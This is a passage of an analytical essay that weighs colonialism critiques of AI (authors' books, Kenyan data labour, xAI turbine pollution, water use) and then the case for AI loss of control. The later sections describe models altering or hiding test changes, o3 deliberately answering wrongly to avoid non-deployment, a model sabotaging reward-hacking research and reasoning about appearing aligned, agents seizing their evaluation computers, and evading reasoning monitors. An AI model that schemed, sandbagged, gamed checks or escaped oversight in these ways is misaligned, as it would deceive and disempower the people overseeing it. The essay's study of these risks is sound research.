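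Only books registered in time with the US Copyright Office qualified. The court rejected requests to widen the list, including some from Italian publishers. Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026) quotes an author who gets nothing for three books because the publisher failed to register them, and only half the payment for the two it did register because the publisher takes the rest. Publishers get half by default if their contract is still in force. Bloomsbury has 14,087 titles on the list and could receive about $21 million.

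People in photographs have an even weaker claim. Birhane describes Tiny Images, a collection of 79 million pictures from the web that researchers used to train image recognition. Its creators estimated that 23 percent of the pictures, about 18 million, contained people. Nobody had asked those people for permission. The creators withdrew the collection after Birhane and Vinay Prabhu reported that some of its labels for people were racist and sexist insults. A person in a photograph usually doesn't own the copyright, so a settlement like Anthropic's would give that person nothing.

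Copying, however, leaves the original where it was. A colonial government that seized a farmer's land left him without it, whereas Bartz still has her novels, her copyright and her readers. She lost the chance to refuse and the fee she might have charged for agreeing. HarperCollins offered authors such a fee in 2024: $2,500 each, half of a $5,000 payment, to let a technology company train on a book for three years. Writers may also lose future sales. In a similar case against Meta in 2025, Judge Vince Chhabria warned that models could flood the market with competing books, but he ruled for Meta because the authors had produced no good evidence that this was happening. "Dispossession" is a fair word for the lost choice and the lost fee, but the lost sales have yet to be shown.

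### Work

The philosopher Matteo Pasquinelli argues in *The Eye of the Master* (2023) that AI imitates the organisation of human labour more than it imitates the brain. He starts with the French engineer Gaspard de Prony, who needed enormous mathematical tables in the 1790s. A few mathematicians chose the formulas, a second group turned them into simple instructions, and dozens of people who knew little more than arithmetic did the adding and subtracting. Charles Babbage saw that a machine could do this last part, and designed one. He also observed that dividing up a job lets an employer pay for only as much skill as each step requires. Pasquinelli thinks machine learning continues this process because developers collect the judgements of many people, turn them into a model, and own the model.

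A case from Kenya shows the division of labour. In 2023 *Time* reported that OpenAI had hired the outsourcing firm Sama to label descriptions of sexual abuse, murder and other violence, to train a filter to keep such material out of ChatGPT. OpenAI paid Sama $12.50 an hour, and the workers took home between $1.32 and $2, or 11 to 16 percent of that. Workers said the texts left them with lasting distress. Sama replied that some staff could earn up to $3.74 an hour and that the $12.50 also had to cover managers, benefits and buildings.

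A 2025 case in the United States was closer to Pasquinelli's theory. Varsha Bansal reported in *Wired* that GlobalLogic, a Google contractor, had laid off more than 200 people who rated and improved the answers of Google's AI products. Internal documents suggested that GlobalLogic was using their ratings to train a system that would rate answers automatically. If so, the workers were helping to build their own replacement and would own no part of it. Google said that the raters worked for GlobalLogic or its subcontractors, which were responsible for their working conditions.

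These workers, unlike the authors, agreed to the work and were paid for it. Whether the wage was fair depends on what it is compared with. Sama's pay was close to the legal minimum for a receptionist in Nairobi, which *Time* gave as $1.52 an hour, and an economist might add that the workers would not have taken the job if they had a better one. Critics compare the wage with what OpenAI paid Sama or what the product earns. The workers' distress is a stronger complaint, because a worker cannot properly consent to reading such material without knowing in advance how bad it will be.

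In *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power* (Hendrix 2024), the researcher Shazeda Ahmed says that some badly paid data workers believe in the industry's promises, although the benefits may never reach them. She attributes this point to the computer scientist Timnit Gebru.

### Air and water

Pollution is a more straightforward kind of taking than copying, because a power plant's neighbours lose the clean air they had. Elon Musk's AI company xAI, now part of SpaceX, built a data centre called Colossus 1 in Memphis, Tennessee. xAI ran as many as 35 gas turbines there that the civil rights organisation NAACP said had no permits. The company later removed 20 and obtained permits for 15, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Administration Tried to Shut Down Pollution Lawsuit*.

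For Colossus 2, also in Memphis, xAI put the power plant across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi. The NAACP says in its complaint that xAI installed at least 27 turbines there between August and December 2025, with a combined capacity of at least 495 megawatts. xAI argued that the turbines were "mobile" because they stood on trailers. According to Route Fifty's *Department of Justice sides with Elon Musk’s xAI in Southaven lawsuit* (2026), mobile generators need no air permit in Mississippi if they run for less than a year, and the state regulator had accepted that these were mobile.

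The NAACP sued over xAI's Colossus 2 turbines in April 2026. The Justice Department tried to have the suit dismissed, partly on national security grounds, but Judge Debra Brown refused. On 30 October she also rejected xAI's argument about trailers, according to The Vanguard USA's *Judge keeps NAACP suit over xAI Colossus 2 turbines alive* (2026). She has not yet decided whether to order the turbines stopped.

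The plant could emit about 1,700 tons of nitrogen oxides a year, according to the complaint, and the NAACP has since put the figure above 5,000 tons. Both figures are the plaintiffs' estimates of potential emissions, not measurements of what people have breathed, and no court has found that anyone fell ill. There is better evidence about who would bear the risk. Tens of thousands of people live, work or go to school close to the plant, and a much larger share of them are Black than in the country as a whole, according to the complaint published by Earthjustice, one of the groups representing the NAACP. Residents have also sued over the noise. People in Memphis share the air but cannot vote in Mississippi, whose officials regulate the plant. Those officials have their own reasons to welcome a company that has announced a $20 billion investment.

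The regulator approved a permit for 41 turbines in March 2026, three weeks after a public hearing, according to the Southern Environmental Law Center's *Inside Memphis' fight against xAI*. By then xAI had been running turbines at the site for months, much as Anthropic took the books before paying for them. In August xAI said it would replace the unpermitted turbines with a larger plant that has a permit, which could take at least a year (Tom's Hardware's *SpaceX loses bid to dismiss lawsuit over xAI data center pollution* (2026)). The case supports Crawford's description of AI as a heavy industry, but it does not show that AI is unusually dirty, because an aluminium works that burned the same gas would cause the same pollution.

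Water is a weaker example, and the figures need checking. The best-known recent book on the subject, *Empire of AI* (2025) by the journalist Karen Hao, got one wrong. Hao wrote about a data centre that Google wanted to build in Cerrillos, near Santiago in Chile, where residents had resisted it for years. According to WIRED (2025), she said it could need more than a thousand times as much water as the whole population used. Andy Masley, who runs an effective altruism organisation in Washington, questioned the figure. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and it has close ties to AI safety.

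Hao (2025) traced the error to a Chilean government document that gave its figures in litres when they were in cubic metres, each of which is 1,000 litres. Dividing the original figure by 88,000 residents and 365 days would have exposed the error, because the result is 0.16 litres per person a day, less than a glass of water. The true figure is about 159 litres. Google's plans allowed the centre to draw up to 169 litres a second, or 5.33 billion litres a year, and the residents used 5.10 billion litres in 2019. The corrected ratio of the centre's maximum use to the residents' use is therefore 1.045, and Hao now writes that the centre "could use more water" than the population.

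Masley, in *Empire of AI is wildly misleading about AI water use*, puts the ratio at only 0.22. Hao uses the most water that Google could have drawn, while Masley estimates what the centre would actually use. A town deciding whether to grant a permit has good reason to look at the maximum, since a company may later use all of it. Expected use is the better measure of AI's actual effect on water. Both figures may not apply, because Google said in 2024 that it would redesign the project to use air cooling.

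Masley also calculates, as Willison reports in *The AI water issue is fake*, that all American data centres consumed about 0.2 percent of the country's freshwater in 2023, when most of their work was not AI. A national figure cannot show whether a particular dry town has water to spare, but this one makes water an odd choice as the main charge against AI.

### Who may record a language

Shakir Mohamed, Marie-Therese Png and William Isaac take a narrower view of colonialism than Couldry and Mejias. In "Decolonial AI" (2020), they use "coloniality" to mean the power relations that remained after colonial governments left. One of their examples is Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that tried out its methods in Nigerian and Kenyan elections before its work in richer countries caused a scandal. Mohamed and Isaac worked at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, and Isaac had earlier co-written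 the Oakland study of predictive policing. The three want AI researchers to learn from the people their systems affect, which makes them more hopeful about reform than many critics.

In "Algorithmic Colonization of Africa" (2020), Birhane questions who gets to produce knowledge about a place. Facebook had used satellite images to map where people live across Africa and presented the project as humanitarian. Birhane objected that a foreign company had given itself the authority to describe a continent. Similar satellite data helped Togo find poor people during the pandemic, so such knowledge can be useful even if Birhane's objection is right.

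Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand, has kept that authority. In 2018 it asked people to read Māori sentences aloud so that it could build speech recognition software, and in ten days about 2,500 people recorded some 310 hours. Foreign companies also wanted Māori speech, but Te Hiku refused to hand over its recordings. Peter-Lucas Jones, who runs Te Hiku, feared that companies would sell the language back to people whose grandparents had been beaten at school for speaking it. Te Hiku wrote a licence based on *kaitiakitanga*, or guardianship, that lets others use the data only in ways that benefit Māori. Hao ends *Empire of AI* with Te Hiku as an example of another way to develop AI.

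The refusal protected Te Hiku's recordings, but it could not stop others from training on Māori audio from elsewhere. When OpenAI released its speech recognition model Whisper in 2022, it listed 1,381 hours of Māori among the audio it had gathered from the internet, more than four times what Te Hiku had collected. Some of this may have been mislabelled English, because OpenAI found that most of its supposed Welsh recordings were. Members of Te Hiku's team still called Whisper a case of colonisation. Whisper does not stop anyone from speaking Māori, and better software from any source might help Māori speakers. But Te Hiku wants to keep the right to decide who builds that software and who profits from it, and a small broadcaster can enforce that right only over its own archive.

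### Whether "colonialism" is the right word

Hao compares AI laboratories with empires. She argues that they claim resources that are not theirs, exploit labour, control the production of knowledge, and justify all this by saying that a good empire must defeat an evil one. Executives make this last argument when they say they must win the AI race or someone worse will. Hao acknowledges that the companies do not use the violence of the old empires.

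Some scholars think such comparisons use the word too loosely. The historian Frederick Cooper complained in *Colonialism in Question* (2005) that writers often combine features of different colonies and centuries into a general "coloniality", then use it to explain the present while skipping the history in between. He wrote before anyone spoke of data colonialism, but his complaint fits it well. Eve Tuck and K. Wayne Yang argued in "Decolonization Is Not a Metaphor" (2012) that decolonisation means giving land back to Indigenous people, and that looser uses of the word let others avoid that subject.

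Couldry and Mejias reply to this kind of objection by distinguishing colonialism's function from its methods. In their view, its function was to take resources on a vast scale, and violence was one way of doing so. But if an office worker in London and a Māori speaker are both being colonised, the word no longer shows what is different about the Māori speaker, whose family experienced actual colonial rule. Mohamed, Png and Isaac avoid this problem by limiting their claim to inequalities with a colonial history. Their claim explains less, but a historian could check it, for example by asking whether a company chose Kenya because of institutions and language left over from British rule or simply because wages were low.

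The choice of theory also affects what counts as a remedy. Even if Sama had paid its workers fairly, Crawford could still object to the mines and power plants elsewhere in the supply chain. Pasquinelli would ask who owns the model that the workers helped to make. For Mohamed, Png and Isaac, the relationship would still be colonial if Kenyan workers were better paid but had no say in what they built. The facts about Sama, Anthropic and Southaven don't depend on any of these theories, and someone who dislikes the word "colonialism" can still ask for consent, payment and clean air.

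### Whom the research serves

Researchers have tested Hao's charge about the production of knowledge more directly than her other charges. Birhane, Kalluri and colleagues (2022), in *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research*, studied the 100 most-cited papers from two leading conferences, NeurIPS and ICML, in 2008, 2009, 2018 and 2019. They read each paper's abstract, introduction, discussion and conclusion, and marked more than 3,500 sentences for the values expressed in them. They defined a value as a property that the papers' writers considered desirable in machine learning research, such as speed. They began with a list of ethical principles and added other values as they found them.

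Performance appeared in 96 percent of the papers, generalisation (working well on new data) in 89 percent and efficiency in 84 percent. None mentioned justice or autonomy. Sixty-eight percent did not mention any social need, and only two papers mentioned that the work might do harm. The share of papers with an author from a company rose from 24 percent in the earlier years to 55 percent in the later years.

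To check consistency, two people marked each of 40 of the papers. They agreed 87 percent of the time on which values were present, but their kappa score was only 0.45, which counts as moderate. Kappa measures how much better the agreement is than chance. In its simplest form it is

(observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Most values are missing from most papers, so two people would often agree even if they guessed. If guessing produced 76 percent agreement, then 87 percent agreement would be a gain of 0.11 out of a possible 0.24, or a score of about 0.46. The study used a more complicated version of the same principle. Individual markings are therefore somewhat uncertain. The absence of any discussion of harm is much harder to attribute to marking errors, and agreement on that question was higher (0.79).

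Birhane and colleagues also conclude that researchers pursue these values in ways that concentrate power. For example, papers usually praise efficiency because it allows bigger systems, though it could also let people with cheap computers take part. This conclusion rests on their interpretation of passages. The percentages alone would not establish it, since a paper on faster training might help a small hospital without mentioning hospitals.

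The findings are also dated. In 2020, after the last papers in the sample were published, NeurIPS began requiring authors to discuss the wider effects of their work. A follow-up, *Automatic Detection of Research Values from Scientific Abstracts Across Computer Science Subfields* (2025), found ten popular values in 100 abstracts, including fairness and effects on society. Its sample covered much more of computer science, so the difference between the two results does not show that machine learning changed.

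The second study, "Computer-vision research powers surveillance technology" by Pratyusha Ria Kalluri, William Agnew and colleagues (2025), looks at what companies and governments could do with the research. It covers more than 19,000 papers from the main computer vision conference between 1990 and 2020, and more than 23,000 patents that cite them. The researchers also took a random sample of 100 papers and patents and coded by hand what each extracted from images. According to Nature Asia's press release (2025), 90 percent of the papers and 86 percent of the patents in the sample extracted data about humans, such as their bodies, everyday activities or the places where they live. The number of papers that contributed to surveillance patents rose fivefold from the 1990s to the 2010s.

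Reading by hand mattered because papers and patents often speak of detecting "objects" when the objects include people, as Kalluri and her co-author Myra Cheng told 404 Media in *How the Surveillance AI Pipeline Literally Objectifies Human Beings*. The result is strong evidence that computer vision is largely about people, but weaker evidence that the field mostly serves the powerful. A driverless car has to detect pedestrians to avoid hitting them, and a patent may describe something a company never makes. The conference also grew enormously over the period, which accounts for part of the fivefold rise.

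Researchers who study power in AI say they have trouble publishing on it. The sociologist Jenna Burrell and the ethicist Jacob Metcalf edited a collection of papers on the subject in 2024, and Metcalf told Hendrix that earlier reviewers had advised some of the authors, in effect, not to name power. Authors whose papers were rejected might say this anyway, but it would also be true if Hao were right, so a fair test would require reading the reviews.

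### Who owns the machines, and who gains from them

Ownership of the computers used for AI has become more concentrated. "Trends in AI Supercomputers" (2025), by Konstantin Pilz and colleagues, covers 500 large AI computing systems. Companies' share of the computing power rose from 40 percent in 2019 to 80 percent in 2025, while the share owned by governments and universities shrank. About 75 percent of the power was in the United States and 15 percent in China. The data cover only a tenth to a fifth of the world's capacity, so these shares are approximate. Most other organisations rent computing power. In 2025 Amazon, Microsoft and Google took a little over 60 percent of worldwide spending on cloud infrastructure, according to the market analysts Synergy Research Group.

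A single site shows how much it costs to compete. Tom's Hardware reports plans for about 860,000 of Nvidia's specialised AI chips at Colossus 2. The $20 billion that xAI has announced for Southaven is thirteen times the record settlement that Anthropic paid to authors. Few universities or governments could spend that much. This concentration weakens the position of authors, data workers and towns, because they have few other buyers if they refuse the terms. It does not prove that anyone was dispossessed, since a few companies also make most of the world's aircraft.

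AI can also benefit poorer people. In Nairobi, where Sama's staff labelled violent texts, the clinic company Penda Health gave some of its clinicians an assistant, built on an OpenAI model, that warned them of possible mistakes. Robert Korom and colleagues (2025) compared 39,849 patient visits with and without it. Clinicians who had the assistant made 16 percent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 percent fewer treatment errors. OpenAI helped to run the study, and patients were not clearly more likely to say they felt better. Fewer errors at a low-cost clinic are still a real benefit, though they don't compensate the people who read the violent texts.

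Access to AI does not guarantee that the poorest gain most. "The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance" (2023), by Nicholas Otis and colleagues, describes an experiment that offered advice from GPT-4, an OpenAI model, to randomly chosen small business owners in Kenya. The average effect was close to zero. Owners whose businesses had been doing well improved their results by about 15 percent, while those who had been struggling did about 8 percent worse, apparently because they had asked for help with much harder problems.

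## The case that advanced AI could escape human control

McQuillan, Crawford and Hao mostly write about AI that does what its owners want. Safety researchers who fear loss of control doubt that owners will always be able to make it do so. The worry goes back at least to I. J. Good, a colleague of Alan Turing, who wrote in 1965 that the first "ultraintelligent machine" would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it. Semafor's *What we’ve learned about the robot apocalypse from the OpenAI debacle* (2023) traces the modern argument from Good to Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) and the blog where Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote. In its current form it has four premises:

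1. AI systems are becoming able to do most intellectual work, including the research that improves AI.
2. Training rewards what developers measure, which may differ from what they mean.
3. A capable system with a wrong goal has reason to keep its resources and avoid correction.
4. Competition leaves developers little time to notice the problem and fix it.

If all four are true, people could lose control permanently. The argument does not depend on machines being conscious or hating anyone.

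### How much AI can do

OpenAI rates its own models by how dangerous their abilities could be. In November 2026 it gave GPT-6.2 Astra a "High" rating for AI self-improvement, its first public release of a model with that rating, according to the blogger thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. The rating means, roughly, that the model helps each OpenAI researcher as much as a very good mid-career engineer would. Thezvi's *AI #193* reports that Anthropic, also judging its own work, has warned prospective shareholders that AI may "imminently" bring dramatically faster progress.

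Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of language models, accepts that AI could worsen cyberattacks, biological weapons and disinformation. He sees no credible way for it to wipe out humanity soon, according to Antena 3's *Avertismentul unui membru din conducerea OpenAI*. Some safety researchers also doubt that language models are the systems to fear. Steven Byrnes of the Astera Institute, interviewed in Shapira's *How Friendly AI Will Become Deadly*, grants that today's models seem friendly but expects later, more brain-like systems to be ruthless.

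### How a reward can teach cheating

After a model has learned to predict text, developers usually train it further by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task, a program or a person scores the attempt, and training adjusts the model to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Reward hacking means getting a high score in a way the developers did not intend. Spider's Web's *Człowiek od OpenAI ostrzega* (2026) compares it to a pupil getting hold of the answers instead of learning the material.

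Suppose a company trains an agent, a model that can carry out tasks on a computer, to repair software. The company wants software that works, but it rewards the agent whenever the software passes a set of tests. Honest work passes 70 percent of the time. Altering the tests passes 100 percent of the time. If the agent alters the tests in a share q of its attempts, its average reward is

0.7(1 − q) + q = 0.7 + 0.3q

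The average rises with q, so training favours altering the tests. In a simple version of training, each round multiplies the frequency of each method by its average reward, then rescales the results to add up to one. The ratio of cheating to honest work therefore grows by a factor of 1/0.7, or about 1.43, every round. An agent that begins by cheating once in a thousand attempts will cheat in more than half of them after 20 rounds and in 99.9 percent after 40. An agent that never tries cheating will not learn it this way, because training can only strengthen behaviour that occurs.

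Inspections may not solve the problem. Suppose inspectors catch half the altered tests and give those attempts no reward. Cheating then earns 0.5 on average, less than the 0.7 for honest work. But if the agent sometimes also hides its changes, and inspectors catch only a tenth of those attempts, hidden cheating earns 0.9. Training then removes the easily caught cheating and strengthens the kind that inspectors miss. The company could subtract two points for every attempt it catches, which would lower the average reward for hidden cheating to 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7, the same as for honest work. It could also give the agent easier tasks, since an agent that passes every test honestly gains nothing by cheating.

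Researchers have seen the basic effect in real models. Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI, gave models maths puzzles and a file containing the answers, and told them not to open the file. Booth reports in *Scientists Have Found a New Way to Control AI's Behavior* that ordinary training taught the models to look almost every time. Goodfire then trained a small "probe" to recognise signs of cheating inside a model and used its readings to adjust the reward. The company says this sharply reduced the cheating, but it has tried the method only on models about 1/300th the size of the most advanced ones.

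Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and among the most pessimistic people in the field, told Persuasion about a similar pattern outside the laboratory. When some users complained to a coding model that it was changing the tests, it apologised, then changed them again and hid the change. These are users' anecdotes, but they match what the arithmetic predicts when inspections are weak.

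Few people in the field now deny that reward hacking happens, but they disagree about how much it matters. The researcher Quintin Pope argued in a 2023 debate, published as Shapira's *AI Alignment Is Solved?!*, that alignment was already basically solved. Evan Hubinger, who leads a team at Anthropic that looks for weaknesses in its safety methods, is much more worried. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (evhub, November 2025), he too considers most current models "pretty well aligned", but he explains why he expects later models to be harder to align.

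### Why a wrong goal might lead to resistance

A system that cheats on tests is a nuisance, but its owner can switch it off. The problem is more serious if the system has a reason to prevent that. Steve Omohundro, a computer scientist, argued in "The Basic AI Drives" (2008) that systems with very different goals would share some subgoals, because money, computing power and staying switched on are useful for almost any goal. Bostrom later called this "instrumental convergence".

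In a simple example, a system can either accept shutdown or stay on and reach any one of three other outcomes, and its goal is a random ranking of all four. Shutdown comes first in a quarter of the possible rankings, so the other three quarters give the system a reason to stay on. With 99 other outcomes instead of three, 99 percent of the rankings do. Alexander Turner and colleagues proved a more general result of this kind in "Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" (2021).

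However, developers do not choose goals at random, and a trained system may not have one stable goal that it pursues as efficiently as possible. Turner has warned against using the theorem to predict what trained models will do. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, takes the danger seriously in *The Adolescence of Technology*, but he also rejects the idea that training must produce a power-seeking system. He thinks models pick up many humanlike motives from the text they learn from, so an argument about a machine with a single goal leaves a lot out. He also complains that some of the most vocal people in 2023 and 2024 demanded extreme measures without evidence to justify them.

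AI governance researcher Ben Garfinkel examined the classic arguments in a 2020 interview with 80,000 Hours, *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments*. One of his objections is that developers improve a system's abilities and behaviour together, in many small steps, so a system with badly wrong goals would usually be a bad product long before it was dangerous. This objection is weaker against a system that behaves well only when inspectors are looking, because that system can be a good product. Despite his objections, Garfinkel considered AI safety and governance a better choice of work than most.

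### Competition

Even if developers see warning signs, they may not stop. Ghaffary observes in *Silicon Valley voices growing concern over existential risks of AI* that slowing down would presumably require fierce rivals to coordinate in good faith, at a time when OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to go public. Moon (2026) reports in *OpenAI reveals more instances of concerning AI model behaviors during testing* that OpenAI has said it doubts the industry can responsibly keep scaling at full speed for much longer. But OpenAI also told Ghaffary that it had recently slowed some development and paused some training over safety concerns. So a company can stop on its own despite competition, at least for a while.

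Because the argument needs all its steps, modest doubts about each can add up to a large doubt about the conclusion. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith worked this out in "Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?" (2022). He gave 65 percent to the possibility of building capable, goal-directed systems by 2070, 80 percent to people having strong incentives to build them, and 40 percent to safe versions being much harder to build than versions that merely look attractive. He then gave 65 percent to some of these systems seeking power in very damaging ways, 40 percent to this leaving humanity permanently powerless, and 95 percent to that being an existential catastrophe. Each figure assumes that the earlier steps have happened, so he could multiply them:

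0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.05

Carlsmith later raised his overall estimate to more than 10 percent. A reader who was certain that safe versions would be much harder to build would change the third probability from 0.40 to 1 and get about 13 percent. The method shows where people disagree, but they still have to estimate the probabilities themselves.

### Training models not to scheme

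Two experiments from 2025 are more informative about actual training. The first concerns scheming, in which a system secretly pursues a goal of its own. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, worked with OpenAI on a way to train models not to do this. The study is one of several the two have done together (Apollo Research, *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, 2026).

Nobody can observe scheming directly, so the researchers measured a proxy they called covert actions, such as deliberately withholding or distorting information that matters to the task. In one test, OpenAI's model o3 came across a document indicating that a model would not be deployed if it did too well on chemistry questions. In its reasoning, o3 described wanting to survive, and it deliberately got some of the answers wrong.

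The researchers taught o3 and a smaller model, o4-mini, a short set of written principles, beginning with a ban on covert actions and strategic deception. The training rewarded the models for reasoning about these principles before acting. Across 26 evaluations that differed from the training tasks, the rate of covert actions fell from 13 percent to 0.4 percent in o3 and from 8.7 percent to 0.3 percent in o4-mini.

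This reduction of about thirty times counts against the view that training can only teach models to hide misbehaviour. But the trained models also wrote more often in their reasoning that they were probably being tested. Covert actions became more common when the researchers removed these remarks from the reasoning, and rarer when they added them. Part of the improvement may therefore come from models behaving better when they think they are being tested. The training also failed to eliminate covert behaviour in a model that the researchers had previously trained to have a hidden goal.

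The problem of models recognising tests has since grown. According to an OpenAI document that thezvi quotes, GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of this than its predecessor, and in some tests it was better at evading people who monitored its written reasoning. In November 2026 Apollo Research announced that six of its staff would work inside OpenAI for four months, checking among other things whether training encourages models to undermine control.

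### When cheating spreads

Anthropic published the other study, "Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL", in November 2025. Its researchers, including Hubinger, wanted to know whether a model that learns to cheat at programming also becomes worse in other ways. They took a model that had only learned to predict text and gave it additional documents describing ways to cheat on programming tasks. One trick makes a program exit early with a signal that the testing software reads as success. They then trained the model by reinforcement learning on tasks from Anthropic's own training where they knew such tricks would work.

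The model learned to cheat, as expected. At about the same point in training, its scores worsened on every test of misbehaviour the researchers ran, although they had not trained it to misbehave in those other ways. When they asked it to help write code for a project on detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work 12 percent of the time. When they asked it simple questions about its goals, half of its responses included private reasoning about appearing aligned while hiding those goals.

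The researchers then tried ordinary safety training, which rewarded the model for good answers in conversations. Afterwards, the model behaved well in similar conversations but still misbehaved when it worked as an agent. The researchers got better results with a simpler method, telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable on these particular tasks. It cheated almost every time, but misbehaviour elsewhere fell by 75 to 90 percent.

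The researchers think the model had learned from human writing to associate cheating with being a bad character in general, and that permission broke the association. If they are right, the misbehaviour spread because of a correlation in the text, much as Rotterdam's system flagged people who spoke poor Dutch because of a correlation in the files. This gives some support to Amodei's view that models inherit complicated motives from people, and it doesn't fit the simpler picture of a machine that pursues a single target.

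The study does not show how often such misbehavior arises in normal training, because the researchers supplied the descriptions of cheating and chose tasks that were easy to cheat on. Some of the tests were artificial. The researchers also said that the misbehaving models were not yet dangerous, because they were easy to catch. But nobody told the model to sabotage safety research, and its sabotage is hard to explain if a model only does what its developers set out to teach it.

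### Christiano's lectures

Paul Christiano drew on more recent evidence in his Hinton Lectures in Toronto from 9 to 11 November 2026. He helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards a model according to people's judgements of its answers, and later headed safety at the US government's main AI agency. He had joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit behind OpenAI, two months before the lectures, but was speaking for himself.

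Christiano defines an AI takeover as a situation in which AI systems pursuing goals decide what happens on Earth, as humans do now. Anyone who tried to stop them, even the American president, would have as little success as one person against the US military. He thinks there is a high risk of this within three years and some risk within six to twelve months. He considers it reasonably likely that many people would die, but he would count a takeover as a disaster even if everyone lived, because people would no longer govern themselves.

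In his first lecture, Christiano argues from the way current systems fail. Training produces models that seek high scores, and punishing them for cheating sometimes teaches them to cheat more cleverly. His main example is from July 2026, when OpenAI agents in a test of hacking skills broke into the website Hugging Face and took control of the computers running their own evaluation. He thinks this followed almost the same course as an attempted takeover would, except that the agents did not see humans as obstacles to overcome or aim to take over completely.

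According to El Diario de Sonora's *Miembro de la junta de OpenAI advierte que un accidente de IA* (2026), he then imagines the same kind of failure with the AI systems of 2028. More capable agents might seize control of a company to protect their scores, spread across the internet, absorb other companies and recruit human allies. At each stage they would have more to lose from human intervention and more means to prevent it.

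The doubtful step in this argument is the inference from a test score to what would happen in the world. In *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, the same blogger, thezvi (2026), agrees with much of Christiano's case but suspects that many people do not believe such an incident could snowball. He lists several reasons it might not. The agents might lose interest once they had their reward, decide that the risks were too great, or give themselves away while people could still stop them. Christiano himself described the harms so far as "very small-scale" in BetaKit's *Pioneering safety researcher Paul Christiano unpacks AI’s “dangerous moment”*.

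It is also unclear how common such failures are. OpenAI disclosed six other cases in September 2026, including one in which a model tried to cover up errors in information it had produced. The company cautioned that isolated cases do not show how often misbehaviour occurs, according to Báo Gia Lai's *OpenAI phát hiện thêm nhiều trường hợp mô hình AI*. Nobody outside the companies knows how many similar runs ended without trouble.

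Christiano's second lecture was about the speed of AI progress. He cited a benchmark of freelance jobs that take a person about ten hours. AI systems completed fewer than 2 percent of them acceptably a year earlier and about 40 percent by November, as Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026) reports. He also said that AI had produced more progress in mathematics in October than had been made in the previous decade. He asked what would happen if machine learning research accelerated in the same way, though he acknowledged that it is "messier" and needs more computing power, according to BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026).

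His estimate of the chance that AI research will keep accelerating had risen from 50 percent to about two thirds in two months, based on data he called low-confidence. Some of the best evidence is private. Three researchers from METR, an organisation that measures what AI can do, spent weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and reached a similar conclusion about speed, but they could not publish what they saw.

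Christiano's best-known estimate is that if people built AI as fast and as easily as they could, the chance of a takeover would be "something like a coin flip". He expects developers to be more careful, and hopes the real chance is much lower. El Diario de Sonora leaves out the condition and presents the coin flip as his forecast for the next few years.

His other estimates concern different events and periods. Fortune's *OpenAI’s former top safety researcher says there’s a ‘10 to 20% chance’* (2023) is the source for the 2023 estimate, Infobae for the September 2026 estimates, and thezvi for the podcast estimates.

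| Date | Event | Christiano's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Takeover in which many or most people die | 10–20% |
| September 2026 | Catastrophic loss of control within one year | 4% |
| September 2026 | Catastrophic loss of control within three years | 15% |
| November 2026, podcast | Loss of control within one year | "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk" |
| November 2026, podcast | Loss of control within one year, if developers take no precautions that significantly slow them down | "significantly more than a 10% risk" |
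| November 2026, lectures | Takeover, if people build AI as fast and as easily as possible | about 50% |

He says that any such number is a subjective opinion, because there is no good model and no set of similar past events to count. The one-year figure seems to have more than doubled in two months, although the two estimates are worded slightly differently. He attributes his increased alarm to the results in mathematics and the reports from Anthropic and METR. He admits that AI has progressed much faster than he predicted, which is some reason to take the direction of the change seriously, but less reason to trust any particular percentage.

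Christiano calls the available fixes promising but partial. Developers can use weaker models to supervise stronger ones, or read a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble, but nobody has shown that either method would control a much more capable system. His organisation, the Alignment Research Center, is working on a theoretical alternative in case current methods fail. He puts the alternative's chance of success closer to 10 percent than to 50.

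### Goals that nobody chose

Safety researchers and critics seldom notice that they both argue against the neutrality thesis. Jerry Kaplan, a computer scientist and entrepreneur who teaches at Stanford, stated that thesis in a 2023 comment on Pueyo's *OpenAI and the Biggest Threat in the History of Humanity*. He called AI a tool that people will use for their own good or bad goals, and wrote that if it does a lot of damage, "that's on us". He argued that a system could override its assigned goals only if someone had designed it to, and that overriding them would then itself be the assigned goal.

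The agent that alters tests is a counterexample to the last claim. Its developers wanted working software and rewarded it for passing tests. Nobody designed it to tamper with them, and it can do so without any user wanting it to. Soares says more generally that developers "grow" these systems, and that people should think of them as something like a strange organism. Kaplan can still reply that the developers are to blame for choosing a bad reward, as Pitt did about the designers of other tools. That is a fair answer about who is responsible, but it doesn't protect anyone from a system that behaves in a way its developers neither chose nor foresaw.

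Critics reject neutrality because they think AI systems serve their owners' goals, such as catching claimants out or replacing workers. Safety researchers fear instead that a system may pursue goals nobody chose, so that even its owner cannot rely on it. Apollo Research reports from its work with OpenAI that, as reinforcement learning went on, models could increasingly favour what a grader would reward over what users had asked for, and even over the stated preferences of OpenAI's leadership.

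Both accounts can be true of the same system. A company chooses which tasks to automate and what to reward, and the training may still produce behaviour the company does not want. If the trouble comes only from the owners' goals, a system that the public owned and ran for its own benefit should be safe. But if it also comes from rewarding a proxy, a public laboratory using the same training would have to worry about the same cheating.

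## How the two research communities formed and grew apart

Most people who study discrimination by algorithms have never worked with the people who study loss of control over AI. Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, objects to calling the divide between them a schism. In "Talking about a 'Schism' Is Ahistorical" (2023), she argues that the word implies a single community that later split, and the early history mostly supports her objection.

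### Two starting points

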